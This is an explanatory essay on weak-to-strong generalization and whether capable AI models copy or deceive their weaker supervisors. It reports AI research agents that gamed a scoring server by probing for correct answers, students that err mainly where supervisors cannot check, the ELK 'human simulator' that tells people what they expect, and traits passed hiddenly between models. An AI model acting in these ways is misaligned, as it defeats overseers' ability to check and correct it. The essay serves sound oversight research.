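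The agents' methods did less well on other tasks. According to Anthropic, the best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, though the code score was still about twice the best result from the methods the researchers had tuned. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code, because it relied on the student's untrained judgments, which were much poorer there. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance.

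In its summary, Anthropic calls the method used in that last trial the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had scored 0.78, so the trial doesn't show how the 0.97 method would have done. They suspect they failed to elicit enough from Claude Sonnet 4, because they had it choose between "A" and "B" without reasoning first.

The PGR of 0.97 is weaker evidence about human supervisors than it seems, because the agents had indirect access to the correct answers. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a PGR each time. Some agents changed one prediction and worked out the correct answer from whether the score rose. Others tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. On coding tasks, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, so they needed neither the supervisor nor the student. Anthropic says it detected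 and disqualified such entries.

Even an honest researcher who tests many methods and reports only the best score will tend to overstate how well that method works. Suppose 100 methods all have a true PGR of 0.5 and luck shifts each measured score by up to 0.1 in either direction. The highest score will probably be close to 0.6. Luck on the chat task cannot explain a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics, so at least some of the best method's improvement must be real. But the agents could identify that method only because a server with the correct answers scored their attempts.

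People supervising a superintelligent AI would have no such server, so they would have to choose a method by testing it on questions with known answers and hope that it worked on the others. The tests on new tasks are therefore a better guide to the human case than the 0.97, and their results ranged from nearly full recovery to harm. Burns and colleagues had a milder form of this problem. They too checked students against correct answers many times while developing their methods, but they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of this process. EleutherAI concluded that developers would need a check more reliable than ordinary human supervision, even if a model happened to learn the right thing.

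### Students that fail where the supervisor cannot see

An average score also doesn't show where a student makes its mistakes. A student that behaves well on everything its supervisor understands, and badly elsewhere, would look reliable to that supervisor. Yang, Shen and colleagues (*Super(ficial)-alignment*, 2024) called this weak-to-strong deception and tested for it by giving students a second goal that conflicted with the first.

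A weak model labelled which of two answers was less harmful, and a stronger student model learned from those labels. Some students trained only on the labels. Others also received a reward for choosing the more harmful answer when they already leaned towards it. A third group trained at the same time on examples that favoured helpful answers, which can conflict with avoiding harm. The researchers then identified questions that a student got right when trained only on the labels but wrong when trained with one of these conflicts. The deception score is the share of these new mistakes made on questions where the student knew the answer and the weak model did not. A model counted as knowing the answer if, after training on correct answers, it gave the right one a probability of at least 75 percent.

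In the first set of experiments, the scores were mostly around 0.2 or higher, and some were above 0.5. They rose as students became stronger and fell as supervisors became stronger. If the conflict causes 100 new mistakes and 40 of them fall in the area that only the student knows, the score is 0.4. Mistakes spread evenly across all the questions would give the same score if that area contained 40 percent of them. A stronger student knows more that its supervisor doesn't, which makes the area larger, so its score should rise even if the mistakes are spread evenly. Yang and colleagues checked this with one supervisor and found that the score rose faster than the area grew, so the size of the area did not fully explain the rise.

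Yang and colleagues suggest that stronger students are more prone to deceive, but the explanation may be simpler. A supervisor's labels are least certain and least accurate on questions it doesn't understand, so a competing goal can override them most easily there. The student could then behave worse on those questions without trying to mislead anyone. They acknowledge a similar ambiguity in a version of the experiment without conflicting goals, where they could not separate deception from the effect of wrong labels.

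The new mistakes would tend to be ones that a human supervisor could not detect, whether or not the model intended to deceive. Training only on labels that were both confident and correct did not solve the problem. That fits the simpler explanation, since such labels provide even less supervision on unfamiliar questions. Bootstrapping through an intermediate model lowered the scores, perhaps because that model understood some of the questions that the original supervisor did not, but the original supervisor still could not detect a substantial share of the new mistakes.

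## Experiments on when a student model copies its teacher's mistakes

Students in most small-model experiments did better than their supervisors, so they cannot have copied every mistake. But BlueDot Impact states as fact, without citing measurements, that superhuman models imitate human errors more often than strong models imitate the errors of weak ones. Burns and colleagues, whose experiments it summarises, said only that they expected this. In his December 2023 talk, Burns said that future models will "probably" be very good at simulating humans.

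"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" suggests that future models may copy human mistakes more readily than the GPT-4 family copied the mistakes of small models, because of pretraining. A model trained to continue human writing has had a lot of practice at predicting what people will say, including when they are wrong. The GPT-4 family had no comparable practice at predicting small AI models. A student can match its supervisor's labels either by doing the task or by predicting the supervisor's answers. If it is already good at predicting the supervisor, training may favour prediction, and the student will give human-level answers when it could have given better ones. This problem, called imitation saliency, could make results from small models look too encouraging.

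### The human simulator

An older argument explains why a model might give its supervisors' answers even when it knows better. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people.
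2. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera goes on showing it.
3. To predict that misleading video, the AI must in some sense know about the tampering. Developers therefore add a component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.
4. They train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.
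5. A reporter could do perfectly in this training by translating what the AI knows into human terms. Christiano and colleagues call this a direct translator. But a reporter could do equally well by working out what a person would conclude from the video, which makes it a human simulator.
6. The two give different answers only when people would be fooled, and the training contains no such situations. Developers might therefore get a human simulator without being able to tell.

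This argument holds even if people never label anything wrongly. Christiano and colleagues point out that any systematic error favours the human simulator, because it can match a wrong label and a direct translator cannot. They reasoned that if 10,000 examples were enough to teach direct translation, training could clearly tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000.

Training might still produce the direct translator if it were simpler than the human simulator, but Christiano and colleagues describe cases where it is not. One uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The AI tracks every cell, while people know only the larger objects they form. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, whereas a human simulator needs only the rules people use to predict how objects behave. If the objects are large enough, the simulator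 can be simpler and faster.

Rewarding other qualities can fail too. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, on the theory that a human simulator would give the same answer whenever the camera footage looks the same. But a human simulator could vary its answers by choosing at random among the situations a person would consider possible.

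These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues looked for any plausible case in which a training method fails, so their examples don't show how often real models become human simulators. In the small-model experiments, students tolerated far more than one wrong label in 10,000, perhaps because small models are hard to simulate.

### How much large models copied small ones

Burns and colleagues found signs of copying. When the gap between student and supervisor was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the labels. Models usually overfit by memorising examples they have seen several times, but these students had seen each example at most once, so they seem to have been learning the supervisor's pattern of mistakes. Some of the mathematical models predict the same rise and fall.

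Stopping each student's training when it performed best would have raised PGR by about 0.05 on human preferences and 0.15 on the language tasks, but identifying that point requires correct answers. On the language tasks, stopping when the student best matched supervisor labels it had not trained on gave about a third of the benefit.

Burns and colleagues also measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer. If a supervisor gets 70 of 100 questions right and the student agrees with it on 80, at least 10 of their shared answers must be wrong. When students were simply trained on the weak supervisor's labels, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, on every kind of task and at every model size. Burns and colleagues took this as evidence of copying, although the student might have made some of the same mistakes anyway. The confidence loss, which trains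 a student partly towards its own answers, reduced agreement mainly on questions the supervisor had got wrong.

Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did. This surprised Burns and colleagues, because larger models have more capacity to learn such mistakes and all the students had trained to match the labels. The result is compatible with the overfitting, since a large student can pick up mistakes during training and still end up with fewer than a small student. They suggest that pretrained models may struggle to fit the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited fine-tuning data. Earlier distillation research had found that models have surprising difficulty matching other models' outputs even when they have the capacity to do so.

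Larger students' tendency to copy fewer of their supervisor's mistakes could reverse when the supervisors are human. If it held, supervising a superintelligent AI would get easier in this respect as models grew. A larger model usually knows more about the task, which helps it disagree with wrong labels, but it is also better at predicting human writing, which could help it copy human mistakes. When the supervisor is a small AI model, the student gets most of the benefit of extra knowledge and little of the extra skill at imitation, because its pretraining taught it little about that particular model's mistakes. With human supervisors it would get both, and the net effect is uncertain.

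Burns and colleagues tried several standard precautions against overfitting: stronger penalties on the model's weights, dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), limiting fine-tuning to a restricted kind of change, and adding random noise to the labels. The students then matched the supervisor less closely, especially early on, but were no more accurate. The researchers noted that such penalties might matter more for students that can fit their supervisors' labels well, which is what critics expect when people are the supervisors.

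### Mistakes chosen by the experimenters

Burns and colleagues tested what happens when students can copy their supervisors more easily. They trained simple classifiers on the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 internal features of a medium-sized model as it processed science questions. Each classifier then supervised others that used more features. A student could copy its supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra features, or do better by using them.

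The students did little better than their supervisors. They matched the supervisors' answers much more often than those answers were correct. The match wasn't perfect, probably because the students had limited data and a light penalty on their weights. The researchers then replaced the supervisors' labels with correct answers and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisors' accuracy. Students trained on these labels did substantially better than the labels.

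They also combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping up to 10 percent of the 300-feature supervisor's labels. The students were about as accurate as this supervisor had been before the flips. This means the students eliminated the random errors, as Ann's student did in the earlier example, and kept the systematic ones, as Ben's did.

In another test, the researchers gave students labels that were all equally accurate but wrong on different questions:

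- those that a real small model got wrong
- a random selection
- the longest questions
- the shortest questions
- those on which the strong ceiling model was least confident
- those that the strong ceiling model got right most confidently

PGR varied widely between these sets of labels, so a supervisor's accuracy was a poor predictor of its student's performance. When the mistakes came from a real small model, students often improved for a while before they began to copy them. They began much sooner when the longest questions had the wrong labels, and often kept improving throughout training when the mistakes were random.

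Random mistakes gave good results, but Burns and colleagues warned that they are very unlike the errors people would make. Mistakes on the longest questions seem more realistic. Someone checking computer code, for example, might approve long programs too readily because reading them carefully takes too long. A student could learn that habit without understanding anything about the reviewer's mind.

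The researchers finally made copying trivial by ending every question with a sentence that gave the supervisor's answer and asked what the student thought.

| Training method | Typical PGR on the original questions | Average PGR with the supervisor's answer in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training on weak labels | About 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 |

The students had the same knowledge of the tasks from pretraining as before, but when they could read the supervisor's answer, they did almost no better than their supervisors. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, though not on most. The students' poor results are the strongest experimental support for the objection, because they show that an able student can fail simply because copying is easy. They don't show that people would be as easy to copy, since a student of human supervisors would usually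 have to predict the supervisor's answer rather than read it, and would sometimes predict wrongly.

### Removing mistakes before training

Developers could try to keep students from copying mistakes by removing the mistakes from the labels. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, had a small model answer each mathematics question ten times and took its most frequent answer as the label. They set aside questions on which its answers varied too much and trained a large model on the rest. The large model then answered the questions they had set aside, and they kept its consistent answers as labels. Finally, they trained a fresh copy of the large model on both sets of labels.

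On a set of school-level problems, PGR rose at each stage for both families of models they tested:

| Model family | All labels | Consistent labels only | With discarded questions relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

A PGR above 1 means the student did better than the same model trained on correct answers (the strong ceiling). The Llama result is less dramatic than it looks, because the supervisor scored only about 5.6 percentage points below that ceiling. The student's accuracy rose from 75.2 to 81.5 percent.

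Filtering too strictly made students worse, because the small model was most consistent on easy questions and strict filtering therefore left an easier set. On a harder set of problems, stricter filtering reduced the average difficulty of the remaining questions from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. The share of questions about counting and probability fell from 10.8 to 4.3 percent. Shi and colleagues had the large model relabel discarded questions to restore some of this lost material.

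The method relies on mistakes being inconsistent. A supervisor with a firm misconception would give the same wrong answer ten times, and the filter would treat it as reliable. Li and Cai proved a related limit for the linear students they studied: without correct answers, comparing several supervisors shows how their errors differ but not the error they share.

### Traits that pass between models

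AI models can also pass on traits that no one could find by checking labels for mistakes. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, by Cloud and colleagues (first released in 2025, published in *Nature* in 2026), called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment, in which researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and then have it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes develops a preference for cats too.

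Cloud and colleagues found this copying when the teacher and student shared a base model, but not when they started from different weights. Their mathematical explanation was that, under suitable conditions, a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher and learns to match the teacher's outputs on any subject will move towards the teacher in other ways too. No human teacher shares a base model with an AI, so this kind of copying seemed able to affect experiments with pairs of models but not human supervision.

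That condition has turned out to be less strict. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave teachers a preference for a particular animal and trained students on numbers the teachers generated. They trained control students on numbers from a model without the preference, then counted how many of the other students ended up with a stronger preference than every control student.

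| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

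Preferences can therefore pass between quite different models, but the effect is usually much smaller. Some of the strongest results between different models came after long training that also made the students worse at language. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that the effect is weaker because a trait acts roughly like a fixed shift in a model's internal activity, and part of that shift is specific to the model, so numbers generated by a different model carry less of it.

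Transfer was more reliable when Tang and colleagues trained students on the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next piece of text. The preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. People who label an AI's answers don't provide anything like these probabilities, so they can't pass on a preference this way.

The teachers in these experiments were all AI models, so the results can't rule out a similar effect with human teachers. They suggest it would be weak, which slightly favours human supervisors. They also give little reason to distrust the original small-model results, because Burns and colleagues mostly paired models of different sizes, which cannot share starting weights. The risk is greater when AI models supervise closely related models. Such a supervisor could pass on an unwanted aim even if all its labels were correct.

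### Whether a student could separate mistakes from the truth

Predicting a teacher's mistakes could also help a student avoid them. Suppose a model knows that people overrate flattering answers. It can predict a high rating for a flattering answer and also recognise that the answer is no better than a plainer one. A model that only noticed which answers people liked might conclude that flattery was part of the task.

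Christiano and colleagues argued similarly that an AI that can predict events, human judgments and the truth should find it relatively easy to point out how a person might be wrong. They suggested training an AI critic to do this, so that people withhold judgment when they would otherwise have been confidently mistaken. Developers could also penalise only answers that people are sure are wrong, and recheck the few labels that most push a model towards simulating people. They thought researchers had many promising ways to deal with wrong labels, and were more worried that a model could learn to simulate people even from perfect labels.

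But training on human labels rewards the model for predicting those labels. A model may have learned the truth and still output what people would say, so developers need a separate way to find the truth.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question, and to answer correctly otherwise. It then used linear probes to read the models' internal activity. On a standard score for telling true statements from false ones, the best probe recovered 89 percent of the difference between the contexts where the model was truthful and those where it was not. On questions harder than those used to train the probe, it recovered 75 percent. This suggests that the models kept track of the correct answer even while giving the wrong one. But they had been trained to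 give both kinds of answer, with a simple cue to switch between them. A model trained only on people's answers might not separate correct answers from mistakes as clearly.

The 2022 paper *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* tested a method that reads answers from a model's internal activity without using any labels. In one experiment, models saw a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the method's accuracy on that model went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The wrong answers did not mislead most of the other models, so those models could not show whether the method holds up when a model is misled.

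Later results are less encouraging. Methods that search a model's internal activity without labels look for a distinction that the model draws clearly and consistently, which may not be the one between true and false. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave a model pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect. When the prompt included a character who agreed with one solution, chosen at random, existing methods became worse at identifying the correct one. The character's opinion was a more prominent distractor than extra punctuation or a change of tense. Most methods also sorted statements about politics by political leaning, even when the model was asked whether they were factually correct.

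Canavan and colleagues also tried training probes on easy questions with known answers, and combining these with the label-free methods, but nothing worked reliably. If human opinion is more prominent than truth inside a model, a search for the model's own beliefs may find human opinion instead.

A better test of the objection would vary how well the student can predict its supervisor. Researchers could pretrain two large models identically, except that one model's data would also include a lot of text written by a particular small model. They would then train both on the small model's labels. If the objection is right, the model familiar with the small model's writing will copy more of its mistakes. If the reply is right, that model will, with suitable training, be better at correcting them. The experiment would also test levels of predictability between those in ordinary small-model experiments,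 where students find supervisors hard to predict, and the test where the question included the supervisor's answer.

Testing the reply with human mistakes requires questions that people usually get wrong but whose answers experimenters know some other way. Questions that people get right can't distinguish a human simulator from a direct translator, because both give the same answers. Researchers could train models of several sizes on people's answers, check that each model can predict both the usual mistake and the truth, and see which one it outputs. They could then try to recover the truth using only questions that people answer correctly, since supervisors of a superintelligent AI could be sure only of those. If recovery improved as models grew, familiarity with human error would look like an advantage. If larger models increasingly output the usual mistake, and probes did too, that would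 be the trend the critics expect.

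## Measurements of how closely AI models reproduce human mistakes

Many people believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. An AI model could reproduce this mistake in several ways:

- It could predict the mistake, by answering correctly when someone asks what most people believe.
- It could make the mistake unprompted, by giving the same wrong answer when someone asks what is true.
- It could adopt the mistake from labels, by starting to give the wrong answer after training on the judgments of people who believe it.

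A model can predict human mistakes, make them unprompted, or adopt them from labels, and it can do any one of these without the others. A doctor, for example, can know what patients wrongly believe about antibiotics without believing it. The objection to the teaching analogy concerns mistakes adopted from labels. Critics expect superhuman models to adopt these mistakes because such models will be good at predicting people, a problem called imitation saliency. Studies of prediction therefore test the critics' reason for expecting this, but they don't test whether models adopt the mistakes. Studies of unprompted mistakes measure how much human error a model has already absorbed before anyone supervises it.

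### Popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measured unprompted mistakes with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best version of GPT-3 answered 58 percent of them truthfully. A person with internet access and about two minutes per question answered 94 percent truthfully.

Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones from the same family. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17 percent less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model's answer described what a mirror is, while the largest model's answer was seven years of bad luck.

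Lin and colleagues counted any answer that avoided a falsehood as truthful, even "No comment", which gave the smaller models an unfair advantage. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where vague answers weren't possible. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so they were not worse at answering questions in general. They had apparently learned more of what people say, including superstitions.

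Later models score higher. In *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025), a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters answered 70 percent of the questions truthfully, as judged by another AI model. Wizwand's *Trustworthiness Evaluation on TruthfulQA*, a list of scores from May 2026, gives 73.4 for a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and 81.9 for one with 235 billion. The larger Qwen3 model did better, the reverse of the 2021 pattern. These scores may come from different graders, and newer models may have seen the answers because the questions have been public since 2021.

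Lin and colleagues had expected that making models larger would do little for truthfulness by itself, and that training them to do something other than imitate web text would do more. If that kind of training explains the improvement, it is only partly good news for human supervisors. People can train a model out of believing that broken mirrors bring bad luck because they know the right answer, but they would not know the right answer to questions beyond their understanding.

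### Fallacies in reasoning

A capable model might make fewer mistakes than a weak one, but mistakes that more closely resemble human ones. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, looked for this pattern using a theory that people reason by keeping several possibilities in mind, and discard some too early when new information seems to favour another.

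For example, suppose either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. It does not follow that Mary has an ace, because John could have a queen while Sally has a king. But in an earlier experiment, 60 percent of people concluded that Mary had an ace.

Richardson and colleagues generated 383 problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy and gave them to 38 models. For each model, they calculated the share of its wrong answers that matched the predicted fallacy. This share tended to be higher for models that ranked higher on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. The correlation was 0.36, so a model's Arena ranking accounts for roughly 13 percent (0.36 squared) of the variation in its ranking for human-like error. Estimates of training computation were available for 19 of the models, and their correlation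 with the share was 0.49.

The models answered 40.6 percent of the problems correctly on average, and correctness did not correlate with capability. If stronger models make as many mistakes as weaker ones and a larger share of those mistakes are human-like, human-like fallacies should also become more common among all their answers. Richardson and colleagues found no significant trend of that kind, but the effect may have been too small to detect among 38 models whose correctness ranged from 19 to 92 percent. *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, had found that human-like fallacies rose from 18 percent with GPT-3 to 34 percent with GPT-4, but it covered only one company's models.

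The models were also sensitive to the order of premises, as people had been in earlier experiments. When Richardson and colleagues reversed that order, most models gave significantly fewer fallacious answers. However, the researchers compared the models with a theory's predictions, not with people's answers to the same 383 problems. They also limited reasoning models to 2,400 tokens of thinking, or a few pages of text, and made no claim about why stronger models' mistakes look more human.

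Tests of other human biases mostly found the opposite. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) found that larger models were generally less biased. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), every model's average answer moved in the opposite direction from the human biases, except for anchoring, the tendency to let a number one has just seen influence an estimate. Models trained to reason at length were not reliably less biased than comparable models without that training. *How Scaling VLMs Trades Cognitive Biases* (2025) tested models that process images as well as text. Larger models usually gave more reliable answers, but in one family, LLaVA, the larger model was more easily swayed by authority.

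### An illusion that fades and one that grows

Averages across many biases can conceal opposite trends. Paape (2026), in *What can LLMs tell us about the mechanisms behind polarity illusions*, studied two sentences that mislead readers:

- "The shareholders that no executives misled have ever filed a suit" can sound acceptable, although "ever" needs a negative word in a different position.
- "No detail is too small to be missed" sounds like advice to pay attention to small details. Taken literally, it means that any detail can be missed, however small.

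Paape gave the beginnings of such sentences to Pythia models with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters. All were trained on the same text, so they differed mainly in size. The illusion about "ever" was weaker in larger models and absent in the largest, while the illusion about small details became stronger with size. Small models tended to continue "No detail is too small to be" with words like "noticed", which make literal sense, while larger models moved towards words like "missed".

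One explanation Paape considers is that the misleading sentence about details has become an idiom, which people use with a fixed meaning that differs from its literal meaning. A model needs enough capacity and text to learn such a rare pattern, so a larger model would learn both the grammatical rule for "ever" and the idiom that breaks the rules. If so, more capable models would make fewer of some human mistakes but more of those that are regular patterns in people's writing.

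The evidence is less clear for the growing illusion than for the fading one. Even the largest model fell for it less than people do, and its result may mark the start of a reversal. Larger models also chose more negative words after "This detail is not too small to be", whose literal meaning calls for a word like "noticed". Paape suggests they may have been reacting to the nearby "not". Paape tested one family of base models and warns that other models can behave very differently.

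### Similar mistakes on different puzzles

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) compared unprompted mistakes in more detail. They used puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For each puzzle, they started with a program that solved it correctly, had a language model propose small changes to the program, and kept the changed versions that produced exactly the wrong answer a person or model had given.

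This worked for about half of people's mistakes and slightly more than half of the models'. Both people and models tended to use rules that were simpler than the correct one or explained only some of the examples. The researchers then trained classifiers to tell from these programs whether a person or a model had made the mistake. They scored the classifiers on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

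| Solver | Puzzles solved | Score for telling its mistakes from people's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 0.58–0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 72.3% | 0.57–0.63 |
| People, first attempt | 59.9% | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium or low effort | 51.0% or 25.0% | 0.68–0.77 |

The models that outperformed people made mistakes that were harder to distinguish from human ones, as critics would expect. However, the stronger models also made fewer mistakes for a classifier to learn from, which may explain part of the result.

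However, people and models mostly struggled with different puzzles. People's success rates correlated with each model's at only 0.30 to 0.34, while the models' success rates correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. A model that oversimplifies as a person would, but on a different puzzle, has not reproduced that person's mistake. A human supervisor might catch the error, because it is on a question the supervisor can answer.

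### Predicting what people will do

The largest test of prediction uses Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) gave models the transcripts and measured the probability each model assigned to the participant's next response. In one experiment, participants judged whether words such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" exist in English. One participant answered that "seaplane" does not exist, so a model scored well on that response only if it had assigned the wrong answer a high probability.

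A study described in The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* compared base models with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions, reason step by step or process images. The base models predicted human behavior better in almost every comparison, but the differences were small. They averaged 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following models and 0.14 for reasoning models, where 0.2 conventionally counts as a small effect. The differences were larger for language tasks (0.18) than for economic games (0.06).

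Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the habits and biases that base models pick up from people. Assistants also commit to one answer where people vary, but this cannot be the only reason they match people less closely than base models do, because they were no better when only their most likely answer counted.

Newer Qwen base models predicted people better than older ones, but the drop in predictive performance from instruction training also grew, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Critics can cite the first trend as a sign that better pretraining makes people easier to predict. Their opponents can reply that people will supervise assistants, not base models, and that assistants are moving away from human behaviour.

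The reply is weak if a little further training can make a model good at predicting people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) had already done this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They created Centaur by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They left the model's original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to only 0.15 percent of its size. Training took about five days.

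On participants left out of the training, Centaur's score was equivalent to giving each actual choice a probability of about 64 percent, compared with 56 percent for Llama and 57 percent for specialised psychological models. It also predicted people's answers to logic questions better than Llama did, although its training included no experiments on logical reasoning. When Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on new tasks from Psych-201, the improvement averaged 0.28 standard deviations, twice the average loss from reasoning training.

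Centaur also reproduced a human weakness at predicting artificial agents. In one experiment, participants had to predict the choices of either other people or an artificial agent in simple economic games. In the role of a participant, Centaur predicted people correctly 64 percent of the time and the artificial agent only 35 percent, a pattern like that of the original participants. Learning to reproduce human choices had not erased the model's knowledge, however. It did about as well as Llama on ordinary tests of ability, and better on some.

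This is closer to adopting mistakes from labels than the other language-model results, because Centaur was trained to match human responses. But the purpose of that training was imitation, whereas a supervisor who labels answers as right or wrong wants the truth, and a capable model may be able to tell which is wanted. Neither Centaur nor Psych-201 separates mistakes from other behaviour. Many of the experiments involved gambles or games with no single correct choice, and a model can predict many of people's correct answers just by knowing the answers itself. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes a newer model of this kind, Chiron, which combines psychological assessments with 1.4 million recorded decisions.

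### Human blunders in chess

Chess lets researchers study human mistakes in a field where machines are far better than people and can reliably identify bad moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) tested how often chess programs choose the move a person actually played. It also introduced Maia, a program that learns to predict people's moves rather than to win. Each version of Maia trained on 12 million online games by players at one skill level.

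| Program | How it chooses moves | Highest match with human moves |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Searches ahead for the strongest move | 41% |
| Leela | Learned to win by playing against itself, and also searches ahead | 46% |
| Maia | Learned to predict people's moves, with no search | 53% |

A player has more than 30 legal moves on average, so all of these scores are far above chance. Stronger versions of Leela matched people more often than weaker ones, with the best scores ranging from 26 to 46 percent. Stockfish's match rate changed much less with strength, but its strongest version was the best at predicting players of almost every level, even fairly weak ones. A program can match many human moves just by playing well, because people often find the good move too.

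Playing strength alone did not make these programs good models of human error. Every version of Maia was almost always better than every version of Leela at predicting both people's good moves and their blunders, or serious mistakes. Letting Maia search ahead made its predictions worse. A separate network, given the position and details such as the players' ratings and remaining time, predicted with 71.7 percent accuracy whether the next move would be a blunder, compared with 50 percent for guessing. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a later version that adjusts to the skill of both players. It improved on the original Maia most when people made errors and blunders.

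Maia also makes human mistakes when it plays. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), a chess study unrelated to the Centaur language model, found that Maia favours captures and checks, as people do, but does not share their reluctance to move pieces backwards. Maia's neural network is based on the same design as Leela's, which can become superhuman after 12 million games against itself. But Maia learned to play like an ordinary person because it was trained to predict human moves.

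That result supports the critics' concern about training on human answers, but unlike a superintelligent AI, Maia had no earlier skill to elicit. A closer test would take a superhuman version of Leela, fine-tune it on the moves of average players, and measure how much of its strength it keeps. A separate question is whether a program that starts without such skill can learn from human games and still outplay the people in them.

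### Comparing human mistakes with those of small models

These measurements partly support the critics' reasoning. Base models are getting better at predicting people, and a small amount of training can improve this ability further, as it did with Centaur. The link between capability and unprompted human-like mistakes is weaker. The correlation of 0.36 describes the mix of errors a model makes, not how often it makes them, and more capable models have scored better on TruthfulQA and several bias tests.

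Neither trend is enough to establish BlueDot Impact's claim, which compares how models copy human errors with how they copy weaker models' errors. None of these studies measured both. Models could get better at predicting people every year and still adopt few human mistakes when trained on human labels, or they could adopt mistakes from people and weaker models equally often.

Researchers could test whether a strong model reproduces people's mistakes more often than a small model's by training one copy of it on labels from people and another on labels from the small model. The strong model should already know the right answers, so that the researchers could count how often training led it to give wrong ones. The two sets of labels would need to be equally accurate, but the comparison could still mislead. Burns and colleagues found that student models copied some patterns of mistakes, such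 as errors on the longest questions, much sooner than others. If people's mistakes followed a simpler pattern than the small model's, the strong model might copy them more often even if it had never read any human writing about the subject.

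## Experiments with people as the weaker teachers

Maia learned to predict human chess moves and played like the people whose games it was trained on. But Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found in *Transcendence* (2024) that a program trained on human games can also outplay all the players in those games. Because the teachers were people, their experiment is closer to the teaching analogy than experiments with pairs of AI models.

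### Chess programs that outplay their teachers

Zhang and colleagues used games from Lichess, a free chess website that gives every player a rating. They trained three models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each model learned only to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without access to the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three levels of strength.

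The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its teachers.

The first two models did better than their teachers only when they nearly always played the move to which they assigned the highest probability. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, which removes mistakes that differ from player to player. Simon similarly improved on his parents' signing by consistently using their most common forms. Zhang and colleagues also proved that an idealised model that plays each move as often as the players did cannot outperform the best of them.

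Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Playing the most likely move raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. A weak player may play reasonably well for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. If different players blunder in different positions, the vote removes the blunders.

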